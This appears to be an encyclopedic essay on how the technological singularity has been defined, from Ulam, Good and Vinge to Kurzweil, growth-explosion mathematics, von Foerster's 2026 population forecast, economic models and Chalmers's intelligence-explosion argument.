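# Defining the technological singularity: surpassing all human intelligence combined, and whether it is a goal or a side effect of AI development

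## Where the term comes from and the ideas it rests on

The technological singularity is a proposed point in history at which technology changes human life so much, or so fast, that familiar patterns no longer hold. Most writers now connect it with artificial intelligence, particularly machines more intelligent than people, but they agree on little else. Some define it by the speed of change, some by a limit to what anyone can foresee, some by a machine that designs its own successors, and some by how AI compares with the whole of humanity.

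In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, both said that the singularity had arrived, and others denied it. Few people on either side said what they meant by the term, so it is hard to tell whether they disagreed about the state of AI or only about the definition. If one person means very fast technical change and another means machines that outthink all of humanity, they can both be right even when they give opposite answers based on the same facts.

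### How the word came into use

The first known use of "singularity" for an event in human history is in a memorial essay for John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, also a mathematician, wrote the essay, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept speeding up and changing the way people live. These changes seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

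Later writers have read more into Ulam's sentence than it supports. It describes a change in the way people live, caused by technology in general. Ulam does not mention intelligent machines, though he could easily have made the link, since von Neumann spent part of his last years on the theory of automata. Ulam's previous sentence is about von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in science. Ulam also gives no argument or date, and he does not say which of the two men used the word.

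I. J. Good, a British statistician, described a different event, an "intelligence explosion" in which machines take over their own design and leave human intelligence behind. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines.

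Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, connected the word "singularity" with machine intelligence. The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction traces the modern sense to a short piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He argued that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He was writing partly as a novelist, and he thought a realistic story set more than a century ahead now needed an intervening nuclear war to hold progress back enough for readers to understand its world.

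Ten years later, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defined the event more exactly as technology creating entities with greater than human intelligence. AI was only one of his routes to it. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users, people might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge saw that this departed from Ulam's sentence, because he thought von Neumann was still talking about normal progress. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he granted that the future becomes unknowable under both ideas, although the cause differs.

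The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the term popular. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Because Kurzweil defines the singularity by the pace and depth of change, his usage is closer to Ulam's than to Vinge's. He also expects machines to exceed human abilities, but as part of a merger after which no distinction between human and machine will remain.

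By 2005, "singularity" could refer to a general upheaval in human life, the arrival of a superhuman mind of any origin, or a steep stretch of a growth curve. Many readers also associated it with Good's self-designing machines. The science-fiction dictionary defines it as the point at which innovation radically transforms society, "especially" the point at which AI outpaces human intelligence, and also as the transition to posthumanity. These events might not happen in the same decade, and one might not cause the others.

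### What a singularity is in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is undefined or near which it grows without limit. Kurzweil uses the simple example y = 1/x. When x is 0.1, y is 10; when x is 0.001, y is 1,000. y exceeds any given number once x is close enough to zero, but it never reaches infinity. At zero, y is undefined because division by zero has no meaning.

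This becomes a claim about history if x is the time remaining before some date. Suppose a quantity grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the present date and T is a fixed future date, both in years. The quantity is 0.1 ten years before T, 1 a year before, and about 365 a day before. It doubles each time the remaining time halves, so it doubles infinitely many times before T. Growth that reaches infinity at a definite date is called a finite-time blow-up.

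A quantity that grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every year, has a finite value on any given date, however large. A steep exponential curve is therefore not a singularity in the mathematical sense, though people often call it one. Kurzweil concedes this about his own forecast. He writes that growth rates stay finite and the curve has no break in it, and that the change only looks like a rupture from the standpoint of "unenhanced biological humanity".

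Ulam's phrase was "essential singularity", which is also a technical term in mathematics. The function 1/x grows in size without bound as x nears zero, whereas a function near an essential singularity approaches no limit, finite or infinite. The standard example is e^(1/x), which is about 22,000 at x = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at x = −0.1. If x may also be a complex number, the function comes arbitrarily close to every value within any distance of zero, however small. Both men knew this mathematics well, but one reported sentence is weak evidence that either had the technical meaning in mind, and "essential" is also an ordinary English word. If either did, the picture was less of a curve shooting upwards than of a point where nothing on the approach reveals what happens there, which would put the conversation nearer to Vinge's worry about prediction than to Kurzweil's curves.

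Physicists use the term for the centre of a black hole. When a massive star explodes, its remnant can collapse until, according to the equations, it has no volume and infinite density. Most physicists take that infinite value as a sign that the theory no longer describes what happens there, not as something an instrument could record. The event horizon surrounds the centre, and no light escapes from inside it. The horizon has a finite size, and Kurzweil notes that the forces are extremely large but finite anywhere they could be measured.

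The metaphor draws on both fields. From mathematics comes the thought of a quantity that outruns every bound as some date approaches. From physics comes the thought of a place where the usual theory gives out and into which nobody outside can see. Vinge relied on the second when he called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded". (Strictly, what keeps outsiders from seeing in is the horizon and not the singularity at the centre. Vinge's image of 1983 runs the two together, harmlessly enough.)

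Some of what the word "singularity" suggests does not apply to the technological kind. A model's breakdown is primarily a fact about the model. It does not imply that anything in the world becomes infinite, that history ends, or that people living through the event would notice a moment when it happened. According to the standard theory, a traveller crossing the horizon of a large enough black hole would feel nothing special. Kurzweil expects something similar of history, because people who merge with their technology would also become better able to understand it. If he is right, whether there is a break at all depends on the observer and when they are looking, and two honest observers in the same year could disagree about whether it was ahead of them or behind them.

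### Smarter than each, or smarter than all together

In current discussion, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds "the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. If the process speeds up with each round, it becomes Good's intelligence explosion, but it could also slow down and eventually stop.

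These ideas are usually discussed together, but they can be separated. An AGI might work for years at a human level without improving its own design. A system that was good at AI research and poor at most other things might start the process of self-improvement before anyone had built an AGI. A superintelligence might also differ from people in more than one way. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human one that runs much faster, from a strong form that is qualitatively better. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

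"Smarter than all humans" is also ambiguous, and much of the dispute over the singularity depends on which meaning is used. The phrase can mean that the AI is smarter than each human individually (the individual threshold), or that it is smarter than all humans taken together, with their division of labour, their libraries and their habit of correcting one another (the combined threshold).

A machine could surpass every individual human without surpassing all humans combined. Ulam reports that von Neumann, in one of his last articles, regretted that no single person could any longer have more than a passing knowledge of more than a third of pure mathematics. Suppose that a machine knew half of it thoroughly. The machine would know more mathematics than any living mathematician, but far less than mathematicians as a group, who also know the other half. Running a thousand copies of it would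 not help, since each copy would know the same half.

An AI that surpassed humanity as a whole would also have surpassed each individual, because humanity can always give a problem to its best member and so should do at least as well as that person. The combined threshold is therefore harder to reach, and how much harder depends on how well people pool their abilities. A crowd adds little to its best member on some tasks, but no individual comes close to matching the group on others, such as keeping the whole of science going.

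Some authors make clear whether they mean the individual or the combined threshold. Good used the individual threshold with a wide margin, since his machine had to "far surpass" any man, however clever. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the combined threshold when they described an intelligence explosion or technological singularity as leading to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". Bostrom's wording, "the cognitive performance of humans", is less definite than it seems. Readers usually take it as a comparison with the most gifted individuals, and on that reading humanity together could still outperform a superintelligence. Vinge's "greater than human intelligence" fits either threshold.

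Both thresholds assume that AI and humans can be separated. Vinge's and Kurzweil's accounts challenge that assumption, and better wording would not solve the problem. On two of Vinge's routes, people are part of what surpasses humans, either because a computer network and its users together become a superhuman intelligence or because a person is closely linked to a computer. In Kurzweil's merged civilization, there may be no separate human side left to compare. Someone who expects the singularity to happen in these ways can still describe it as a change in pace or as the end of reliable prediction, but can hardly describe it as AI overtaking humanity.

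### Whether anyone is aiming at it

The second dispute is about whether the singularity is intended. Good opened his paper with the claim that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which makes the machine a goal for anyone who accepts the claim. Vinge thought the decisive step might surprise even the researchers who took it, and he imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". He also thought that economic and military competition would lead the world to the singularity even if every government understood the danger and feared it. On his account, the singularity may be a side effect, meaning a result of an action that is neither its aim nor a means to its aim, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

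Whether the singularity is a goal or a side effect depends on which event the term refers to. A laboratory can set out to build a machine that outthinks any living scientist. It is much less clear how one could set out to cause the upheaval Ulam described, because the overall pace of technology depends on thousands of firms and inventors acting for their own reasons. Many companies' AI systems could also together surpass all human intelligence combined without any one company having planned it. People who say developers are pursuing the singularity and people who say they are causing it unintentionally may therefore both be right, if the first group means Good's machine and the second means Ulam's acceleration.

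## The singularity as runaway growth or the failure of prediction

A singularity in Ulam's sense, or in Kurzweil's, is an event in world history, and it can be defined without describing what happens inside a machine. This avoids disputes over how to measure intelligence, for which there is no agreed method. Economic output, population and the price of computing have long statistical records. Runaway growth would appear in these records whether it came from a superhuman mind, a network of people and computers, or an advance in biology, and even a critic who denies that machines can think would have to accept the figures. A definition based on foresight is just as neutral, because it depends only on whether people's expectations of the future still hold up. Both definitions also relate closely to what most people care about, which is how much their lives will change.

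The difficulty is to tell a singularity from growth that is merely fast. For curves, at least, mathematics offers a clear dividing line.

### Growth that has a date in it

Suppose a quantity x helps produce more of itself and grows according to dx/dt = k·x^(1+e), where k is a positive constant and e is a fixed number (not the base of natural logarithms). Its proportional growth rate is k·x^e. If e is zero, that rate is always k, and x grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If e is above zero, the percentage rises as x rises.

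To solve the equation, collect the x terms on one side, which gives x^−(1+e) dx = k dt. Integrating from a starting value x0 at time zero gives (x0^−e − x^−e)/e = k·t, and solving for x gives

x = (x0^−e − e·k·t)^(−1/e).

The bracket starts out positive and shrinks steadily, reaching zero at t = 1/(e·k·x0^e). As the bracket nears zero, x exceeds every bound. This is a finite-time blow-up, and it occurs for any e above zero.

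Suppose x starts at 1 and grows at first by 2 per cent a year, so k is 0.02. If e is 1, x blows up after 1/0.02, or 50, years. The table compares this with exponential growth from the same start.

| Year | Exponential growth (e = 0) | Growth with e = 1 | Growth rate with e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 2% a year |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2 | 4% a year |
| 40 | 2.23 | 5 | 10% a year |
| 45 | 2.46 | 10 | 20% a year |
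| 49 | 2.66 | 50 | 100% a year |
| 50 | 2.72 | no value | no value |

The two columns are fairly close for half of the period, so someone with noisy data could easily mistake one for the other. The date of the blow-up also depends heavily on e. It comes after 500 years if e is 0.1 and after 5,000 years if e is 0.01.

The date is more than a figure of speech because every observer on the curve calculates the same one. The time remaining is always 1 divided by the product of e and the current growth rate. With e equal to 1, the growth rate in year 25 is 4 per cent, which leaves 25 years, and in year 45 it is 20 per cent, which leaves five. Observers in both years therefore calculate that the date is year 50. Exponential growth has no such special date, because someone who starts measuring a century later sees exactly the same curve in larger units.

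Since no real quantity becomes infinite, the blow-up date is best read as the date by which the equation must have stopped being true. Anyone who predicts a singularity on these grounds is therefore betting that the feedback will last long enough to change the world enormously before something stops it.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known prediction of this kind is about human population. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*.

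In most animal populations crowding slows growth. The three authors suspected that humans were an exception, because humans communicate and cooperate. A larger population is a larger coalition against hunger and disease, so its growth rate might rise with its size, which is the equation above with x as the number of people alive. They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve of this type that lay closest to them:

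N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the population and t the year. The typical gap between estimate and curve was about 7 per cent. The exponent corresponds to an e of about 1.01, so over two thousand years the growth rate had been almost exactly proportional to the number of people alive.

The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, in the middle of November 2026. A hundredth of a year is nearly four days, so this figure doesn't fix the exact day. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen also points out that the fitted date had an error of five and a half years either way.

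The claim behind the joke was serious. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have used the formula and the evidence of his time to predict the date within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. Observers in different centuries would therefore have roughly agreed on the date, as expected if the curve was real. But the formula is not a law, despite its close fit over two millennia, because extending it backwards puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

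The forecast did well for three decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* entitled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, thinks the forecast started to become less accurate around 1993, and *End of the world in 2026?*, a page with an interactive version of the model, dates the divergence to around 2000. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a population can be level with a curve while growing more slowly than it. In 1994 the formula implied growth of 3 per cent a year, about twice the actual rate.

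After that the gap grew quickly. For the middle of 2025 the formula gives about 131 billion people, which NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026) compares with a United Nations estimate of 8.2 billion. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives a population of about 8.3 billion for October 2026. The predicted day has since passed, and the forecast fails even at the late end of its error margin. If the true date had been in 2032, the formula would still have required some 33 billion people in November 2026.

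The equation fit past population growth well but later failed because it made growth depend only on the number of people and left out how they decide how many children to have. According to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), growth had sped up because medicine, hygiene and better food supplies kept more children alive, but once survival improved, families had fewer children, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the model's lack of any limit on resources, but scarcity poorly explains what happened, since low birth rates now worry rich countries such as Japan and South Korea, where hunger is not the constraint.

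Cohen concludes that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculates that the birth rate would have to fall to about half its level at the time. According to NDTV, it is now slightly less than half that level. The decline happened mostly without the taxes and laws the authors expected it to need.

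The data also fixed the date less firmly than the error margin of five and a half years suggests. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve that has a slightly larger exponent and goes to infinity around 2100 fits the same history reasonably well. The margin covered only the uncertainty that remained if the model was right.

An essay on the SSC Podcast (2019), which its author labels very speculative and credits largely to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, treats this history as a singularity that was under way until falling birth rates stopped it. More people produced more inventions, which made it possible to feed more people, until greater wealth stopped leading to more children. AI could restore the loop if money can buy artificial researchers. A curve's fit to the past matters less than whether the feedback behind it still operates, which is a better lesson to draw than that all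 such curves are nonsense. The von Foerster paper had good evidence for the fit but very little for the feedback.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecast rests on a broader loop, which he calls the "law of accelerating returns". He claims that technologies help to produce their successors, so the pace of progress rises in proportion to the progress already made. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that run on the old ones. In an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he assumes that computing speed is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing speed, which makes both grow exponentially. He then adds that success attracts money. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, so does the growth *rate* of knowledge, and knowledge follows a double exponential, of the form exp(a·exp(b·t)). A double exponential eventually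 exceeds any ordinary exponential, but it still has a finite value on every date.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually slows down. In his account, computing has moved through electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each improved slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and these successive S-shaped curves together form a long exponential. The weak point is the assumption that a successor will always be ready in time, since four past transitions are little evidence for a general law.

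Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the pace doubles every decade and each decade is counted at its final pace, the century contains 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460, such years. But there is no unit for measuring a "year of progress". His evidence for the doubling is partly a chart of major events, from the origin of life to the computer, in which the gaps between events shrink towards the present.

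This invites the objection that an exponential curve looks steepest near the present, whatever the present date is. If a quantity doubles every decade and is plotted up to 2026, the last decade accounts for half the height of the graph, and the early part looks flat. The same graph ending in 1926 looks identical, with the apparent take-off in the 1910s. Someone who drew such a curve in any period would conclude that it was about to turn vertical. The chart of great events has a related problem, because people remember recent events in more detail than remote ones.

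Kurzweil responds to the complaint about memory by saying that he combined fifteen lists of events by different compilers, among them the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend. This addresses the bias of any one compiler, but not a bias they all share from living in the twentieth century. His answer to the point about exponentials is better. He gets his date of 2045 by comparing machine computation with a fixed quantity, the capacity of unaided human brains, rather than from the shape of the curve.

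The answer works, because a fixed human benchmark does pick out one point on an exponential curve. But the singularity is then defined by a comparison between machines and people, and the curve only helps predict when it will happen. The definition therefore loses the advantage of not needing such a comparison.

The curve is also hard for statisticians to check. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* notes that Kurzweil is reluctant to turn his ideas about productivity into figures for economic growth. Economists have been more willing to give such figures.

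### Growth explosions in economic models

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two types of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment. In Type II, output becomes infinite in finite time. Steady growth of 2 per cent a year, or even 30, is neither type. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, place both types at the end of a longer list of effects that standard models allow, including a fall in the growth rate and a permanent but limited rise.

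A Type I explosion follows if machines take over every task in producing goods. Output is then A·K, where K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, software) and A is the level of technology, and labour is no longer an input. If people save a fraction s of output, capital wears out at rate d and technology improves at rate g, output grows at g + s·A − d. The growth rate rises because A keeps rising. For example, if s is 25 per cent, d is 5 per cent, g is 2 per cent and A starts at 0.3, output initially grows at 4.5 per cent a year. After 35 years A has doubled and growth is 12 per cent; after 70 years growth is 27 per cent. Growth speeds up even though the pace of invention stays the same, because machines now make machines and each generation is more productive.

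If machines also take over the production of ideas, the explosion becomes Type II. New ideas then arrive at the rate K·A^φ, where φ measures how much existing ideas help in finding new ones. Because capital grows along with technology, A can stand in for K, which gives the blow-up equation with e equal to φ. Any φ above zero yields a singularity, at time 1/(φ·A0^φ) in this simplified version.

A more surprising result in the chapter is that a Type II explosion does not require complete automation. Suppose that machines do a share α of the work in producing goods and a share β in producing ideas, and that labour and capital can replace each other fairly easily (the Cobb-Douglas case). Write σ for the strength with which ideas raise output. A Type II explosion then occurs whenever σ·β is greater than (1 − α)·(1 − φ). If α, β and φ are all one half, σ only has to exceed one half. In a note on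 his own copy of the chapter, Charles Jones says that the last step of the published proof is wrong and credits the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one, so the result stands.

A good deal depends on that "fairly easily". If human work and machine work are poor substitutes, the tasks that still need people limit growth, however fast everything else becomes, and growth cannot explode until machines can do all of them. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks "weak links". He observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. American growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year for 150 years, despite the arrival of electricity and computers. He still thinks it distinctly possible that automated intelligence will raise that figure, though slowly at first.

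By the same reasoning, an explosion of intelligence need not cause an explosion of output. Aghion and colleagues model a self-improving AI whose cognitive ability, A, grows at the rate A^(1+ω). If ω is above zero, ability becomes infinite in finite time. But if production also requires physical tasks, output may rise only modestly unless the AI finds ways to speed up innovation in those tasks too. On the economists' definition, then, a vastly superhuman mind would not by itself be a singularity. Their account of partial automation also allows for a singularity without anything most people would recognise as such a mind.

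In a footnote they class Kurzweil's singularity as Type I and Vinge's, apparently, as Type II. The double exponential supports their classification of Kurzweil. Vinge is harder to classify because in 1993 he gave no equation, only the phrase "an exponential runaway", and exponential growth, strictly speaking, belongs to neither type.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, looked in the data for the easy substitution on which runaway growth may depend. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) presents a model in which the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital, such as computers and software, and everything else that production needs. This elasticity measures how readily firms switch to an input as it becomes cheaper. If it is below 1, cheap computing accounts for a shrinking share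 of costs and eventually ceases to matter, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". If it is above 1, information capital takes over production, and since it also produces itself, growth accelerates without end.

In Nordhaus's simulation, the elasticity is 1.25, the labour force is constant and information capital improves by 10 per cent a year. Growth is unremarkable for decades, then goes off the chart after about 70 years. By year 80 wages are rising by 200 per cent a year, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. This is a Type I explosion, which has no blow-up date, so Nordhaus has to choose a threshold. He uses growth of 20 per cent a year, at which an economy doubles in just under four years, though nothing in the model makes 20 a better choice than 15 or 30.

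He first considered whether growth would rise because consumers spent a growing share of their income on the goods whose prices fall fastest. American data since 1929, in 89 categories, show the reverse, although this slows growth by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year. High demand alone could never produce a singularity in his model. He then ran six tests on the supply side. The paper was published in 2021, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has since turned the approach into a set of indicators updated monthly. The table shows Nordhaus's 2017 results beside the Stanford readings from July 2026.

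| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous | No indicator: hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive; threshold around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | Negative | No indicator: direction unclear |
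| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive; threshold over 100 years away | Mild on two series, strong on one |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | No indicator: hard to measure |

The date of 2100 is an extrapolation. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital receives about 80 per cent of national income. Capital's actual share was about 40 per cent and had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, so at that rate it would take about 85 years to reach 80 per cent. Nordhaus calls such projections primitive, and he did not know why the share was rising. The clearest result was for productivity, whose growth peaked in the 1950s and had fallen to about 1 per cent a year between 2000 and 2014. Robin Hanson, an economist, concluded in *Failed Singularity Model* that the evidence rejects four of the six predictions.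 That slightly overstates the evidence, at least in the 2017 table, where the elasticity result is ambiguous because the estimates lie close to 1, the value that divides the two futures.

The Stanford economists keep three of the six signs and add others, including interest rates and electricity generation. Of their 12 indicators in July 2026, two showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. Overall, they see "no decisive evidence". They drop the ratio of capital to output because it might well fall in a fully automated economy, where each machine would produce more and more. A falling ratio therefore cannot count against a singularity, which weakens one of Nordhaus's negative results.

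An indicator can also be rated "strong" without any acceleration. The researchers fit a trend to each series up to 2019, hold it flat from 2010 onwards, and simulate how far chance alone would carry the series from that level. A reading above 95 per cent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, so a series that keeps rising at its old pace will eventually pass this threshold. Both of the strong indicators (the share of capital in income, and the share of software and research in business assets) are continuing long upward trends, so neither is evidence that anything has sped up. The indicators that measure speed directly, the growth of output and of productivity, are neutral.

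None of this rules out a near-term singularity. In Nordhaus's simulation, the figures look ordinary for decades before they take off, and the blow-up curve in the earlier table is still growing by only 4 per cent a year at its halfway point. Economists could use statistics to confirm a singularity of this kind, but only late. Detecting one earlier requires studying its causes, which means returning to the question of what machines can do.

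### The point where models must be discarded

Vinge defined the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded," a definition that does not depend on growth statistics. He thought signs of its approach were already visible. Science-fiction writers had once placed the unknowable millions of years ahead, but they came to feel "an opaque wall across the future" that was getting closer. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

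The argument that we cannot predict events beyond the singularity rests on an analogy. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which can only test possibilities in the real world. Humans can test them in their heads, thousands of times faster, and no animal could have foreseen what humans would do with this ability. A mind far beyond ours would be to us as we are to animals. The same point can be made without the analogy, since anyone who could work out in advance every idea such a mind would have would already be as clever as it is.

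This establishes less than the word "wall" implies. A weak chess player cannot predict a strong program's moves but can predict very confidently that the program will win. A butterfly that flees from anything large has a crude but useful model of human beings. We may be unable to predict the means a cleverer mind will choose, and sometimes its aims, but if we know its aims, the outcome may be easier to foresee than before. The orbits of the planets would remain predictable in any case. Another version of Vinge's essay, *Technological Singularity*, has "our old models" where this one has "our models". The milder wording is easier to defend, since new models that work can replace old ones.

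Models can also fail because change slows down. Demographers had to discard von Foerster's formula in the 1990s, as population growth slowed and families became smaller. If the failure of a well-tested model were enough for a singularity, the end of the population explosion would count as one. Vinge therefore needs to add that models fail because change has become too fast or too strange, so his definition again depends on measuring a rate of growth or comparing minds.

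Another worry about defining the singularity as a failure of prediction is that the limit of foresight may move forward as people approach it. People have never been able to see far ahead. A forecaster in 1926 could not have described 2026, but at every stage of the century the next few years were fairly clear. If the limit is always some decades away, no one will ever reach a singularity defined this way.

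Whether the limit of prediction recedes as people approach it depends on the kind of growth. Suppose that people can foresee the world only until some key quantity has doubled. Under exponential growth with a doubling time of 20 years, the limit is always 20 years away. On the blow-up curve with e equal to 1, the quantity doubles when half of the remaining time has passed. People can see 25 years ahead fifty years before the blow-up, five years ahead ten years before it, and six months ahead one year before it, so the limit converges on a fixed date. Vinge's definition therefore describes an event only if change accelerates roughly as it does in a blow-up, or if there is a sudden jump, such as the first superhuman mind, that people cannot see past from any distance. Vinge believed there would be such a jump, and wrote that the singularity would "loom vaster and vaster" as it approached and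 might still come as a great surprise.

The definition also depends on whose prediction fails. Vinge describes the change "from the human point of view", but that view varies from person to person. Most people in 2026 could not say how a language model works, and to that extent their models of the world have already failed, while an engineer's have not. A mind that thought a thousand times faster than ours would experience one of our years as a thousand, which would give it plenty of time to see the next step coming. Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with such minds, publishes forecasts for the decades around his singularity, which would make little sense if he thought it was unpredictable. A complete definition would have to specify who is predicting, what they are predicting and how far ahead.

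A failure of prediction could in principle be measured. Forecasters on public platforms give probabilities for events, and their accuracy is usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If half of the events asked about occur, a forecaster with no other information does best by always answering 50 per cent, which scores 0.25. A forecaster who always answers either 80 or 20 per cent, and leans the right way four times in five, scores 0.16. A singularity in Vinge's sense would be the time when the best human forecasters' scores, on a broad set of questions about the following year, rose to 0.25 and stayed there.

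The measure would have serious faults. Forecasters answer only the questions that someone thought to ask, and Vinge had in mind surprises that nobody would think to ask about, so scores could stay good even if the questions missed the important events. Scores also depend on the mix of questions. A year full of close elections produces worse scores than a quiet one, and a war or a pandemic can make them much worse even if no new kind of mind has appeared. A fair test would require repeating the same types of question for decades, and no existing record was built for that purpose.

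If AI systems could still predict the next year accurately after unaided people no longer could, there would be a singularity by the measure of human forecasts but not by that of machine forecasts. People could narrow the gap by consulting the machines, as they already consult weather models whose calculations no one could do by hand. Whether human prediction had failed would then depend on whether a forecast counts as people's own when they can use it but can't follow how it was made.

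## The singularity as machines designing better machines

Growth statistics and failed forecasts can reveal a singularity only through its effects. In Good's "intelligence explosion," the cause is machines taking over their own design.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, has long insisted that this idea is separate from Kurzweil's and Vinge's. In a 2007 page for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, he points out that the three ideas conflict in their strong forms. Extending Moore's law (the doubling of the transistors on a chip about every two years) to 2099 assumes that invention will continue at the pace human inventors set. If machines do the inventing, that pace should change, and if Vinge is right, nobody can forecast 2099 at all.

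The threshold for an intelligence explosion is a single machine that is better than the best human designer at one skill, designing machines.

### Good's argument

Good's argument has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any person can.
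4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same holds for its successor, and for every machine after that, so human intelligence falls far behind.

Good goes straight from the third step to the explosion, and the philosopher Chalmers (2010) later spelled out the fourth in *The Singularity*. The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because if ten thousand engineers built the first ultraintelligent machine, its superiority to each of them would not show that it could match what they did together. The obvious fix is to run many copies of the machine, but then the argument needs a premise about how well the copies cooperate. Good (1962) had already suggested one in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Machines could exchange information so quickly that they would act as a single machine, whereas human committees rely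 on speech.

The same essay describes how the explosion could happen. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a human baby. For a little more money, they could build one with that of a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine. By "explosive" Good meant progress far faster than any science had ever seen, which is a more modest claim than growth to infinity. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the main hope of an explosion lay in specially bred human geniuses. But he thought that unlikely, and guessed that the explosion would come in 1978.

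In 1965, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to be built by the end of the century and thought it would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He declined to guess what principles its successors would use, since machines would design them. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

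Most of the later debate concerns the fifth step, the claim that each machine is better than its maker by some unspecified amount.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers restates the argument as a set of premises, so that an opponent has to say which one is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He claims that, unless something intervenes, there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

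He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it faster. Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds, but nobody can simply extend it to make more intelligent ones. Copying a brain has the same limitation, because a more accurate copy isn't more intelligent. By contrast, designers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

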